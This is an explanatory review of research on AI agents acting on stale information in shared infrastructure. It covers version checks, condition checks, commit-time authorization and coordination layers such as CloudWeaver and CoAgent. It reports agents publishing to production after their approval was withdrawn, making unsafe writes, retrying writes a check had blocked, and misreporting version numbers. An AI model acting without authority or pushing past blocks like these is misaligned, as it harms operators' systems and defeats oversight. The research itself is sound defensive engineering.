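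Their remedy, PlanFence, stores with each plan the exact versions of the facts behind it. Before an important action, it requests the current versions from the owners and lets the action proceed only if F, C and H agree. Otherwise it fetches what has changed and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, PlanFence blocks the action.

In 30 further workflows, the requirement changed once between planning and acting. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, and so did a system that kept the same records in a central store. A policy that only refreshed the agent's memory completed none, but it was at a disadvantage because it refreshed the memory only after the model had chosen its action.

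In a later, fairer test of refreshing, the acting agent received the current requirement before it chose an action, and it chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. A refresh at the right moment therefore works quite well, even for an agent that has inherited an outdated plan. Yet none of the 30 tasks ended correctly, because a second agent auditing the result still read the old requirement and reversed the correct action. PlanFence gives the verified facts to the auditor as well.

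To detect an outdated plan, a checker needs a record of what the plan was based on. S-Bus, an existing checker, logs what each agent reads and tests whether that information is still current. After a handoff, it detected none of 30 outdated plans because the new agent had read only the revised requirement. When Chen and colleagues supplied the versions each plan was based on, it detected all 30. Both systems depend on the application to declare which facts matter, so neither would detect a change in an undeclared fact.

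Checking at the time of the action also has to compete with announcing every change to every agent. With N agents, d facts per action and ν rounds of checking, checking sends less data if the number of changes per action exceeds

ν · d · (cost of one query) / ((N − 1) · cost of one announcement)

In replays with five agents over simulated mobile networks, checking added between 143 and 237 milliseconds of delay per action across a 64-fold range of update rates, while the delay from announcements grew from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds. Announcements added less delay than checking until there was more than about one change per action. Both delays are small for an infrastructure agent that spends seconds or minutes on each decision.

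### When the system changes faster than the agent can decide

The time the model needs to make a new plan is harder to reduce. Chen and colleagues simulated a replanning time of two seconds while the requirement kept changing. PlanFence and the central store each completed 16 of 30 actions when the requirement changed once every four seconds on average, 4 when it changed once per second, and none when it changed twice per second. These counts are close to the 18, 4 and fewer than 1 that exp(−r · g) predicts for a two-second gap. Both systems completed all 30 actions when only unrelated facts changed, at two changes per second.

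An agent could keep replanning instead of giving up after one new plan. If any relevant change during an attempt spoils it, the agent needs exp(r · g) attempts on average, where r is the rate of relevant changes and g is the length of an attempt. With two-minute attempts, the average is 1.2 attempts if a relevant change arrives every ten minutes and 7.4 if one arrives every minute. During an incident, when changes come in bursts, an agent that will act only on an up-to-date plan may never act.

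Even a plan that passes the last check can be out of date when the action takes effect. In these simulations, PlanFence allowed 252 actions, and for one of them the requirement changed about nine milliseconds after the owner had confirmed it. Checking before the write can't rule this out, however late the check happens, so preventing it requires the backend to check as the write takes effect.

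## Which check should run at the moment of the write?

A backend can remove the check-use gap by testing a condition and making the change in one indivisible step, so the tested facts cannot change before the write. If the test fails, nothing changes and the caller gets an error. Programmers call this a conditional write, and the test is a write-time check. Merging a check and an action into one tool only shortens the gap, because the facts can still change between the two steps.

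### How conditional writes work

The basic form of this check is a processor instruction called compare-and-swap. A program supplies a memory address, an expected value and a new value. The processor stores the new value only if the address still holds the expected one, and no other program can change it between the comparison and the write. Suppose two programs each read a counter at 5 and try to add one. The first changes it to 6. The second also supplies 5 as the expected value, so its write fails, and it has to read the counter again before changing it to 7. With unconditional writes, both programs would store 6 and one addition would be lost.

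Comparing values can miss a change that someone has since reversed, as with the disk that a colleague attached and then detached. Many systems therefore give each resource a version number that rises with every change, including a reversal.

Web services use tags for the same purpose. The server sends a tag identifying a resource's current version, and the client returns it in an If-Match header with its change. If the resource has changed since then, the server rejects the request with status code 412. According to an HTTP specification edited by Fielding, such conditions prevent "lost updates", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. After a rejection, http.dev's *if match* advises the client to fetch the resource again, reapply the change to that version and submit it with the new tag.

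In Kubernetes, the version number is a field called resourceVersion. A client that replaces an object should include the version it read, and the API server returns "409 Conflict" if the object has changed since. According to the Kubernetes documentation, such an update can be hard to complete on a busy object, even if the other changes affect fields the client isn't editing. The alternative is a JSON Patch, which changes individual fields and can include tests of their current values, for example "set the number of copies to 5 if it is now 3". Such a patch usually succeeds even if unrelated fields change often. A patch with neither a version nor a test overwrites the fields it changes, whatever their current values.

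Databases offer transactions, which group reads and writes so that they take effect together or not at all. At the strictest setting, "serializable", the result must be one that the transactions could have produced by running one after another. The database cancels a transaction that would break this rule, and the program has to retry it. A transaction can also lock the rows it reads, so other writers have to wait. Both methods protect only data read inside the transaction, so if an agent read a list ten minutes ago, the program must read the relevant facts again inside the transaction and compare them with what the agent saw.

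A version check, such as If-Match or resourceVersion, blocks the write if the resource has changed at all since the agent read it. A condition check blocks the write only if the facts that make the action safe no longer hold. Examples include a test in a JSON Patch and AWS's refusal to delete a disk that is attached to a machine.

### An audit update and a failed validation

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, illustrate the difference with an agent that has to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion, and that the record is at version 17. Promotion is safe as long as those facts hold and the data is intact. Before the agent's write arrives, one of three things happens:

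| Change | New version | Global check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails a validation | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit updates the record | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring tool writes a note elsewhere | 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global check blocks the write after any change in the system. The version check gives the same result for the audit and the failed validation, because both raise the version number from 17 to 18.

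In a database, each check is part of the command that makes the change. In simplified form, the version check is:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'sales-data' AND version = 17
```

The condition check replaces the version with the facts themselves:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'sales-data' AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
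  AND integrity = 'OK'
```

If no row matches, the database changes nothing.

Giving each field its own version number would avoid the block after the audit, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes a refund of £80 when the limit is £100. If someone lowers the limit to £90, the fact the agent relied on has changed, but the refund is still allowed. If someone lowers it to £50, the refund is no longer allowed. A check can distinguish these cases only by evaluating the rule again with the new limit.

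Lyu and colleagues' system evaluates only the conditions that depend on the changed fact. In a small test with saved and resumed jobs, it evaluated an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 for a full check. With 4,093 recorded reads, it took about 9 microseconds, compared with 2.6 milliseconds for the full check. The difference is negligible for a single agent that spends seconds on each decision, so speed is no reason to avoid condition checks.

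### The checks on a real database

Zheng and colleagues compared the checks in ShiftGuard, a test with sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting an artifact, rolling back a release and granting a role. Each operation has a written list of conditions. The test covers five kinds of fault:

- the agent's reading is out of date
- a completed change is not yet visible
- a write succeeds but the reply times out
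- an operation succeeds only in part
- someone changes the policy or the resource while the agent is deciding

Each kind of fault comes in two versions that look the same to the agent, one that invalidates the action and one that is harmless. Other cases have no fault.

Three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) produced 3,456 proposals, each naming an action, a resource and the resource's expected version. Zheng and colleagues saved these proposals and replayed them unchanged under every check, so any difference in outcome comes from the check. They ran the replays first in a simulator, then on a PostgreSQL database, where a second program made the conflicting change at the worst moment. A separate checker used the database's log to evaluate each write.

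Without a check, models that always acted made unsafe writes in 41.7% of cases, meaning that the write took effect although its safety conditions did not hold. The test's design fixed this rate by including a change that made the write unsafe in 480 of the 1,152 cases per model, so it doesn't estimate how often agents do harm in practice. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify these cases, because it was in the top tenth of the scale for 87% of proposals and hardly differed between safe and unsafe ones. This is expected when nothing in the context reveals the change.

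The clearest comparison uses scripted proposals that always specify the right action. These trials tested each check against 1,600 invalidating changes and 1,600 harmless ones. A needless block occurs when a check stops a safe action.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Needless blocks | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Read again, then write | 100% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Global check | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
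| Version check | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Transaction with a row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

These percentages follow almost entirely from the design of the trials. The version check blocked all 1,280 harmless changes that altered the resource's own record and none of the 320 that altered only monitoring data. With a different mix of the two kinds, it could have blocked anywhere from 0% to 100% of the harmless changes. The trials do show that the checks work as intended on a real database under deliberately bad timing, and that each takes less than a millisecond.

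The zero in the condition check's first column is weaker evidence than it looks. The checker is separate software, but the same researchers wrote both its requirements and the conditions it judged, and the two lists are nearly identical. If both lists contain the same mistake about when it is safe to promote a snapshot, the checker would not catch it.

Rereading before the write did not help in these trials because the second program always made its change between the reread and the write. Zheng and colleagues also ran a test in which changes arrived at random. In the busiest setting, sixteen programs each made 20 changes a second, and agents waited 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. When one change in ten was harmless, unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. Rereading just before the write cut the unsafe share to at most 0.2% across all settings. But in this test a program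 did the rereading and wrote within about a millisecond. If the model has to read the result and issue another call, the gap between the reread and the write is thousands of times as long.

The random test also showed that a version check blocks many attempts needlessly on a busy system. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, these needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. At 70%, the condition check completed 77.8% of attempts safely, compared with 33.5% for the version check and 3.5% for the global check. The global check did so badly partly because unrelated routine writes also triggered it.

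### Who should supply the version number?

A version check requires the version number of the reading the agent relied on. The model can write that number into its request, or the harness can record it when serving the reading. Zheng and colleagues replayed the three models' proposals both ways. When the check used the number supplied by the model, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the number recorded by the harness.

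All of these unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had seen. If the model reads version 17, the record moves to version 18, and the model then gives 18, the check passes although the model has never seen version 18. Llama-3.2-3B, tested separately, made unsafe writes in 14.8% of decisions, and in 31.7% when the researchers collected its proposals again on other hardware. The rate stayed at or below 1.1% for every Qwen and Gemma model, including the small Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't seem to be the main factor in how reliably a model copies the number. A wrong number can also block a safe action.

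If a model adds one to a Kubernetes version number before sending it back, the write would more likely be blocked needlessly than go through unsafely, because version numbers often jump by more than one. In one example in the documentation, the version goes from 10596 to 11020 between two changes. Clients are supposed to return the version unmodified, and a harness can do this without involving the model.

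The harness must also record the version number from the reading on which the plan was based. In the earlier shipping example, the acting agent had the latest version of the order but followed a plan based on an older one. A version check that used the agent's latest reading would let the shipment through.

### Missing and mistaken conditions

A condition check protects only against changes that someone thought to include. Zheng and colleagues made several faulty versions of their condition check and ran each against the same 1,600 invalidating changes:

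| Defect | Changes that led to an unsafe write |
|---|---|
| Does not test whether policy allows the action | 20.0% |
| Tests policy in an outdated copy | 20.0% |
| Does not test the operation's own precondition, such as "the job has failed" | 16.2% |
| Does not test whether someone has already done the action | 10.0% |
| Does not test whether the data is intact | 0.0% |
| Omits both of the last two tests | 15.0% |
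| Tests another resource of the same kind | 36.2% |

Checking policy against an outdated copy was as bad as not checking it, because the check missed every policy change. Checks therefore have to read the authoritative state rather than a cache. The integrity check seemed redundant because the check for already completed actions caught the same cases, but when both were missing, unsafe writes rose from 10% to 15%. A missing check can therefore go unnoticed until someone changes another one.

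Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover:

- something starts to use an artifact after the agent has read that nothing does
- the approval for a new role expires
- someone promotes a newer snapshot first
- another process starts changing the same credential
- the quota runs out before the agent adds workers to a job

Each of the five hazards got past the condition check in all 20 trials. The researchers chose hazards that the conditions didn't cover, so this result was certain and doesn't show how often real conditions are incomplete. The version check stopped three of the five without anyone having to anticipate them. It missed the other two, the new use of the artifact and the exhausted quota, because those changes were in other tables.

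The version check's result of three out of five probably overstates how well it would work in real systems. In the test, an expiring approval sets a field on the record, which raises the version. A real approval may expire because its end time has passed, without anyone writing to the record, and the version check would miss that. Promoting a newer snapshot also sets a flag on the older one in the test, but many systems would change only the newer snapshot's record, so a version check on the older one would miss the promotion.

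### When the deciding fact is elsewhere

An obvious repair for the artifact hazard is to add a condition that the reference table contains no entry for the artifact. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 100 trials for each combination:

| Check before deletion | Reference added before the deletion starts | Reference added while the deletion is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact's own fields | 100% unsafe | 100% unsafe |
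| Artifact's fields and reference table | 0% | 100% unsafe |
| Same, after first locking the artifact | 0% | 0% |

The second version fails when the changes overlap. The program adding the reference holds a lock on the artifact, so the deletion command starts and then waits. When it resumes, it may still read the reference table as it was when the command began, before the new reference was added. In the third version, the deletion obtains the lock before issuing a new command to look for references, so it finds the new one. This raised the median time of a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

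The repair works only if every program that adds a reference also takes the lock. A team can arrange this in its own database, but it can't make a cloud provider's services or a colleague's scripts take the lock. Kubernetes doesn't support transactions across several resources, so a client can't delete one object on the condition that another is unchanged.

A separate system often handles authorization. In one variant of ShiftGuard, the runtime asked an authorization service for permission, then wrote with a condition check that covered everything except the permission. If someone withdrew the permission between those two steps, which happened in 9.1% of all scripted decisions, the write always went through. When changes arrived at random, at most 0.5% of attempts were unsafe, because the gap between the steps was short.

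Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, concentrates on this problem. Suppose an agent prepares a deployment and its only approval is then withdrawn. The software to be deployed and its target are unchanged, so a version check on them passes and the agent deploys without permission. His proposal, commit-time authorization, requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact action as it takes effect. The justification must include:

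- an approval that is still valid
- the facts on which the approval depends, such as the version the approver saw
- completion of any earlier steps
- a match between the approved action and the one about to happen
- permission for the path by which the action arrives, for example a branch of the workflow that nobody has cancelled

The system must check that all of these conditions hold for the same justification, not just that each one holds separately. Suppose one person approves a change to a ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and a second person approves the change at that version but then withdraws the approval. A system that tests each condition separately finds a valid approval (the first) and an approved version that is current (the second), so it allows the change. But the only approval that still stands is for version 7.

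If approvals and resources are in different services, the approval service issues a reservation, a permit for one exact action that works once and soon expires. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 300 requests prepared by five models. If-Match allowed the write whenever only the approval had changed. Rereading the approval caught earlier withdrawals but missed later ones. The reservation blocked the write in both cases, but still allowed the action when a second valid approval covered it.

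The reservation limits the remaining risk but doesn't remove it, because once issued it stays usable until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval a moment later. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes valid actions more likely to arrive too late. Like ShiftGuard, the method also depends on someone declaring every relevant fact and on all writes going through the protected service. Santos-Grueiro says his tests don't estimate how often agents act without authority in general.

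### What agents do after a block

A block stops one write, and the agent then decides what to do next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models one of four messages after each of 1,839 blocks. An invalidating change had caused every block, so retrying the same action was always wrong.

| Message | Agents that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a reading from a copy that may lag | 48.2% |
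| The version has changed, with the authoritative state | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the authoritative state | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the drop in retries from 48.2% to 1.6% came from two earlier changes. Showing the authoritative state lowered retries by 21.6 points, and reporting a failed precondition instead of a changed version lowered them by another 21.5. Naming the failed condition lowered them by 3.6 more, less than the five points that Zheng and colleagues had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

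The models also differed widely in how often they tried again after a blocked write. When given the authoritative state and a message that the version had changed, Qwen3-4B tried again after 1.2% of blocks and Llama-3.2-3B after 86.7%. Llama's rate fell to 13.3% only when the message reported a failed precondition.

Retries are more dangerous with a version check than with a condition check. After a version conflict, an agent normally fetches the resource again and resubmits the change with the new version. If it does this without reconsidering whether the action is still safe, the second attempt passes the version check and does the harm the first would have done. A condition check blocks the second attempt too. The zero unsafe writes recorded for the version check cover only first attempts, and a harness that automatically retries with the latest version loses most of the protection.

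The experiment doesn't show whether clearer messages make agents too cautious, because retrying was always wrong and a model that gave up after every block would have had a perfect score. Giving up after a needless block leaves safe work undone, and an agent can't tell from a version check alone whether a block was needless.

Stronger models seem to respond better when a check blocks a write. Santos-Grueiro had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix software bugs and publish the result to production, but withdrew the production approval without telling them. Without a check on the approval, the agents published to production in all 12 runs. With the check, the service refused to publish to production. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agent then published to the test environment, for which it had a separate approval, and in the remaining run it stopped. The release instructions named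 this fallback, so the agents didn't have to find it. In another test, with Gemma 4 31B and the same three models, the agents read the current state after each of the 20 refusals before trying to write again.

### Choosing between the two checks

An operator can add a version check to any resource that has a version number, without knowing what makes an action safe. The check catches changes to that resource that nobody foresaw, but it also stops the agent every time an unrelated field changes. A condition check avoids those unnecessary stops, but someone has to write down the conditions for each operation, and the check misses any hazard they forget.

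In the earlier disk example, after thirty minutes, a version check blocks about 95 of every 100 deletions, 26 of them unsafe and 69 safe. A condition check with complete conditions blocks only the 26 unsafe ones.

Real conditions are seldom complete. Let w be the chance that the resource has changed, v the chance that the action has become unsafe, and c the share of unsafe cases that the conditions cover. If an unsafe write costs U and a needless block costs B, the condition check has the lower expected cost when

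(1 − c) · v · U < (w − v) · B

If the conditions cover 95% of the unsafe cases, the condition check is better when an unsafe write does less than about 53 times as much harm as a needless block. Restarting a service that didn't need it probably falls below that threshold. Deleting a disk that holds the only copy of the payroll data is far above it, so a version check is better there even if it stops the agent most of the time. This calculation assumes that the version check catches every unsafe case, which isn't true if the fact that determines whether the write is safe is in another table or system.

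A version check can also block an agent's write because of the agent's own earlier change. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket together, both approved at version 7. The first change raised the version, so the service refused the second. For long jobs with many small writes, the harness would have to update the expected version after each of the agent's own changes, but not after anyone else's.

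Operators can use more than one check. Kubernetes, for example, lets a client put both a version and tests of particular fields into a patch. A system could also keep a list of fields whose changes are known to be harmless, such as audit dates and labels, and block the write if any other field has changed. Forgetting to list a harmless field would cause needless blocks, whereas forgetting a condition in a condition check can lead to an unsafe write. This approach would still miss changes to facts stored outside the resource, and neither ShiftGuard nor commit-time authorization tests it.

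## What changes when several agents and people alter the same system?

Other agents and people can change a system without an agent's knowledge. Suppose each of them changes the shared resources once every ten minutes on average. If an agent acts two minutes after checking those resources, the chance that one other party has changed them in between is 18%, as in the earlier example. With four other parties, it is 55%. The real chance is probably higher, because one alert can send several agents and engineers to the same few resources at once.

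How often agents were measured acting on outdated values depends heavily on the task. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o on three workloads. In 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, respectively, agents wrote results based on values that had changed since they read them. Khan designed the two extreme workloads to give extreme results, so the figures don't show what is typical. Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. *Position* (2026) argues that many failures of multi-agent systems are of this kind, and that slow models make them more likely by leaving more time between reading and writing.

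### When each write looks safe on its own

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a failure of two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. A repair agent had to find every service running a faulty software image and restore the correct one. A release agent had to prepare a canary for one of these services, called geo. A canary is a copy that later receives a small share of real traffic as a test. The run went as follows:

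1. The repair agent listed the services and found three with the faulty image, including geo.
2. The release agent read geo's image, which was still the faulty one.
3. The release agent created the canary with that image.
4. The repair agent fixed the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the correct image. The release agent would have copied the repaired image if the repair had come first, and the repair agent would have found the canary in its list if the release had come first.

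Version checks and condition checks on the resources involved would not have stopped this. Geo still had the faulty image when the release agent created the canary, and the three services were unchanged when the repair agent fixed them. Giving each agent its own resources to change would not have helped either, because the two agents never wrote to the same resource. The repair agent's final check did list the canary, but the agent dismissed it as outside its task, so Lyu and colleagues' argument that a stronger model would have done no better is debatable.

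### Why provider errors are poor feedback

When two requests conflict, the provider often rejects one. The agent gets the error only after it has planned and sent the action, and has to guess which of the causes described earlier is responsible. It also can't tell from the error what the other party is trying to do.

Li and colleagues give the example of a virtual machine that one agent wants to delete for good and another wants to replace by deleting and recreating it. The outcome depends on who acts first:

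- If the replacing agent deletes the machine first, the other agent's deletion fails because the machine no longer exists. The replacing agent creates the new machine, and the other agent, which is still retrying, deletes that one too.
- If the agent that wants the machine gone acts first, the replacing agent's deletion fails. It sees that the machine has gone and creates a new one.

Whichever order the operations run in, one agent fails to get the result it intended, and neither learns that the other was making a conflicting change. The first case happens only if the retried deletion also applies to the new machine, for example because it has the same name. If the deleting agent instead treated "does not exist" as success and stopped, the replacement would survive in both cases, but only by accident.

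### CloudWeaver: coordination before the provider

CloudWeaver, the design by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier, puts a separate layer between the customer's tools and the provider's API. This layer stores the global state as a graph of resources and the relations between them, such as which disk belongs to which machine. The graph also records who owns each resource, who changed it and why. Each agent session has access only to its own resources and those that others share with it.

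CloudWeaver handles a request in five steps:

1. It works out what the request would change in the session's view and checks that the request is valid there.
2. It translates these changes to the global graph and determines which locks and how much capacity the request needs.
3. Just before execution, it checks the request again against the current global graph, which other sessions may have changed in the meantime.
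4. It takes the locks and reserves the capacity. If it can't, it keeps the request from the provider and rejects it, queues it or retries it, depending on policy. The agent gets a conflict report that names the disputed resources and the intention behind the operation that is in the way.
5. If step 4 succeeds, it sends the request to the provider and updates the graph and the affected views with the result.

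The locks also cover related resources. While an agent creates a machine, CloudWeaver locks that machine and marks its subnet (the range of network addresses it belongs to) as in use. Other agents can still create machines in the subnet, but nobody can delete it. CloudWeaver also uses reservations to keep agents within shared limits. If a region has room for ten more processors and three agents request four each, CloudWeaver admits two of the requests and stops the other before it reaches the provider.

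In the virtual machine example, the deleting agent could learn from a conflict report that somebody is replacing the machine. But in the design Li and colleagues describe, each lock covers a single operation, and a replacement consists of two. No lock would block a deletion that arrives after the new machine is ready, so the agent would have to learn of the replacement from the machine's recorded history. Li and colleagues have not reported a test of this example.

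A trial on Azure used six operations from three sessions. Session A created a resource group (a container for related resources) and a network, while Session C created an unrelated resource group and network. Sessions A and B then each added a subnet to A's network.

| Execution | Time | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 33.03 s | 6 of 6 |
| Everything that is ready, at once | 18.33 s | 5 of 6 |
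| CloudWeaver | 25.55 s | 6 of 6 |

Azure does not allow two subnets to be added to the same network at once, so in the unrestricted run it rejected one of them with the error "AnotherOpInProgress". CloudWeaver added the subnets one after the other and ran the unrelated work in parallel.

One trace of six operations shows that the design is feasible, but not that it is reliable. The comparison also omits the option of retrying the rejected request. Operations in the serial run took 5.5 seconds each on average, so a retry might have finished at about the same time as CloudWeaver. Retrying is the right response here because the two subnets are compatible, but in the virtual machine example it destroys the other agent's work. CloudWeaver's advantage over retrying should therefore be that it lets agents distinguish these two situations. The trial used a fixed list of requests, so it doesn't show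 whether agents use that information well.

CloudWeaver also depends on rules for each provider, such as Azure's limit on changes to a network. Li and colleagues checked the locking protocol with formal methods, but it would not prevent a conflict if a rule were missing or an engineer contacted the provider directly.

### CoAgent: letting the model repair the conflict

The database methods described earlier, locking data and restarting a cancelled transaction, cause little delay when a transaction takes milliseconds. An agent may work for minutes, so a lock blocks others for minutes and a restart discards minutes of work.

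CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. They work at the same time and their writes take effect immediately, but the result should match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later one. That agent's model then judges whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the affected steps. Notifications only go down the order, because two agents that kept notifying each other could go on revising forever.

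When writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them with a reversal that each tool prepares in advance, then reapplies them. A tool that deletes a database, for example, saves a copy first. Irreversible actions, such as a payment, have to wait until every agent higher in the order has finished.

In the canary case, CoAgent notified the release agent when the repair agent fixed geo. The release agent read geo again and changed only the canary's image, 6.4 seconds after the fix. Lyu and colleagues compared this with other methods, first on the canary case and then on ten pairs of conflicting tasks that included it:

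| Method | Time in the canary case | Canary's final image | Average speed over ten pairs, relative to serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | about 1.5 |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Correct | 1.04 |
| Cancel and restart | 63.7 s | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | 1.4 |

The task pairs came from simulated office work and Kubernetes administration, and each ran ten times per method on DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. The researchers wrote one task in each pair to conflict with the other, so that figure doesn't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work. Locking was slow because agents read widely at the start and then often waited for each other's locks. Restarting used 1.83 times as many tokens as serial work, compared with 1.15 times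 for CoAgent.

CoAgent was correct about 5% less often than serial execution. In five of its 100 runs, an agent misjudged whether a notification it had received mattered. If every conflict carries an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one such error in twenty conflicts is 64%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these errors, but they did not test any on these pairs.

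Reversing a change by reapplying an old configuration doesn't undo what the faulty version did while it was running, such as corrupting a customer's order. CoAgent also requires every change to go through a tool that declares what it reads and writes, so it would not detect changes an engineer makes from an ordinary command line.

A second agent, the ToolSmith, can write these tools as needed. Over 71 Kubernetes tasks, it built 25 tools. A working agent that used them solved 63 of the tasks, while an agent with an unrestricted command line solved 45. This test didn't involve competing agents, so it doesn't show whether the declarations are complete enough to reveal every conflict.

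### S-Bus and the reads that nobody records

A system can also use an agent's traffic to infer what the agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that holds shared documents and logs which version of each document it has sent to each agent. When an agent writes to one document, the server rejects the write if any other document in that agent's log has changed since the server sent it.

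Suppose an agent reads a database schema written for PostgreSQL and starts writing a migration script. Another agent then switches the schema to SQLite. An ordinary version check on the script would pass, because nobody else has touched the script. S-Bus rejects the write because the schema has changed, and the agent has to reread the schema.

In one test, four agents running on GPT-4o-mini each designed one part of a data pipeline and read the parts written by the others. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) relied on an outdated version of another part. With it on, none of 638 did, but the check rejected about one write for every one that succeeded. The 92% rate is largely explained by all four agents changing their parts at the same time. Khan did not measure whether the check led to better designs.

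The check can make the result worse. When all the agents wrote to the same document, a model acting as judge found contradictions in every run with the check and in 85.6% of runs without it. The check had preserved every agent's contribution, including the incompatible ones.

S-Bus can check only the reads it observes, so an agent with an empty log always passes. On a set of programming tasks, agents fetched only 26.1% of the documents they referred to during the step in which they referred to them (16% to 49%, depending on the subject), and took the rest from their context. If a write relies on several facts and one has changed, a check that covers 26.1% of those facts misses the change about 74% of the time, assuming each fact is equally likely to be the one that changed.

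However, S-Bus covers more than the 26.1%, because its log keeps earlier reads. If an agent fetches a document at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the server can still compare the version from step 5 with the current one. Over a whole session, the log contained 99.8% of the documents that agents said they had used. But agents overstated their use, and after correcting for this, Khan puts the coverage of genuine reads below 70%. The check would then miss at least 30% of relevant changes.

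S-Bus doesn't track facts that an agent learned without fetching them from the server, such as those from a colleague's message, a note in memory or another agent's summary. This is why it missed the outdated plans in the earlier handoff test. It also doesn't detect new items that should have been in an earlier list, so it would not have prevented the canary failure.

A log of reads can also include data that is irrelevant to the agent's task. In the canary case, only geo's image mattered to the release agent's task, but the agent had listed the whole cluster. Because three of the listed services had changed, the cancel-and-restart method discarded about 32 seconds of the agent's work.

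### Bringing outside changes back into Terraform

The cloud provider's audit log records people's changes even when they bypass every coordination layer. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses this log to correct drift, a difference between the infrastructure a team has declared and what is running. The paper's interviews at a major cloud provider suggest that drift often begins with legitimate work. For example, an engineer may fix a setting through the web portal during an incident because editing the Terraform configuration would take too long.

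The danger is greatest before anyone adds a manual change to the configuration. If an engineer raises a memory limit by hand at 2 a.m. to end an outage and an agent runs "terraform apply" at 9 a.m., Terraform restores the old limit and the outage may return. The agent may have read the configuration a second earlier, and the file may not have changed for weeks, so rereading the file or checking its version doesn't reveal the problem. Terraform's plan lists the new limit, but as a difference to correct.

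NSync, the system that Yang and colleagues built, reconciles drift in two stages. In the first stage, it removes read-only calls and repeated attempts from the audit log. A model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource, and NSync cancels out temporary changes, such as when someone attached a disk and then detached it. In the second stage, an agent edits the Terraform configuration to match the changes that remain. The agent can check its edits with read-only tools but can't apply them to the live system.

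The NSync evaluation covered 372 cases of drift in five projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. The baseline was a general agent with file and command-line tools. Both NSync and the baseline used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

| | Baseline | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one correct in three attempts | 71% | 97% |

The 80% figure is the better guide for an operator, because three attempts help only if someone can recognize the correct one. The researchers could do this only because they already knew the intended configuration. They also created the drift by applying altered Terraform configurations, so Terraform could express every change, which may not be true of changes people make by hand.

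Some of the baseline's errors would have been dangerous in a live system. After reading Terraform's plan, the baseline sometimes concluded that applying the current configuration would fix the drift, which would have undone the outside change. NSync gives its agent a shorter report that lists only the resources that have drifted and where the configuration defines them. Without this report, NSync's success rate within three attempts fell from 98% to 60% on the project used for this test.

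NSync treats every outside change as one to keep. If an engineer opened a network port for debugging and forgot to close it, NSync would write the open port into the configuration, and Terraform would then maintain it. The audit log shows who made a change but seldom why, so a person who knows the reason should review the edits. Until then, pausing automatic runs of "terraform apply" on the affected resources would be prudent. Li and colleagues object that NSync acts only after the configuration and the cloud have diverged, so it can't prevent the conflict that caused the divergence.

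### Should the model or the platform coordinate?

Li and colleagues argue that the platform should handle coordination. A better model makes better plans, but it still depends on the information it gets from the system. In the virtual machine example, an agent can't work out from a "does not exist" error that another agent is halfway through a replacement. If every agent has to guess what the others are doing, their guesses add to the uncertainty. A lock avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

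The best argument for relying on the model is that only the agent has a record of what its plan depends on. An agent that listed the whole cluster appears to the platform to depend on all of it. The release agent could tell that only one image mattered and repair the canary in seconds, whereas locking and restarting methods made it start over.

Studies also disagree about how much overhead conventional methods add. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, locking and restarting erased nearly all the time saved by parallel work. Khan found that checking for conflicts at the end of each operation added about 8% to token use on one workload, while locking multiplied it by 1.6 to 2.3. Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that were bound to conflict, which makes restarts frequent. Conventional checks may therefore add little overhead where agents seldom conflict.

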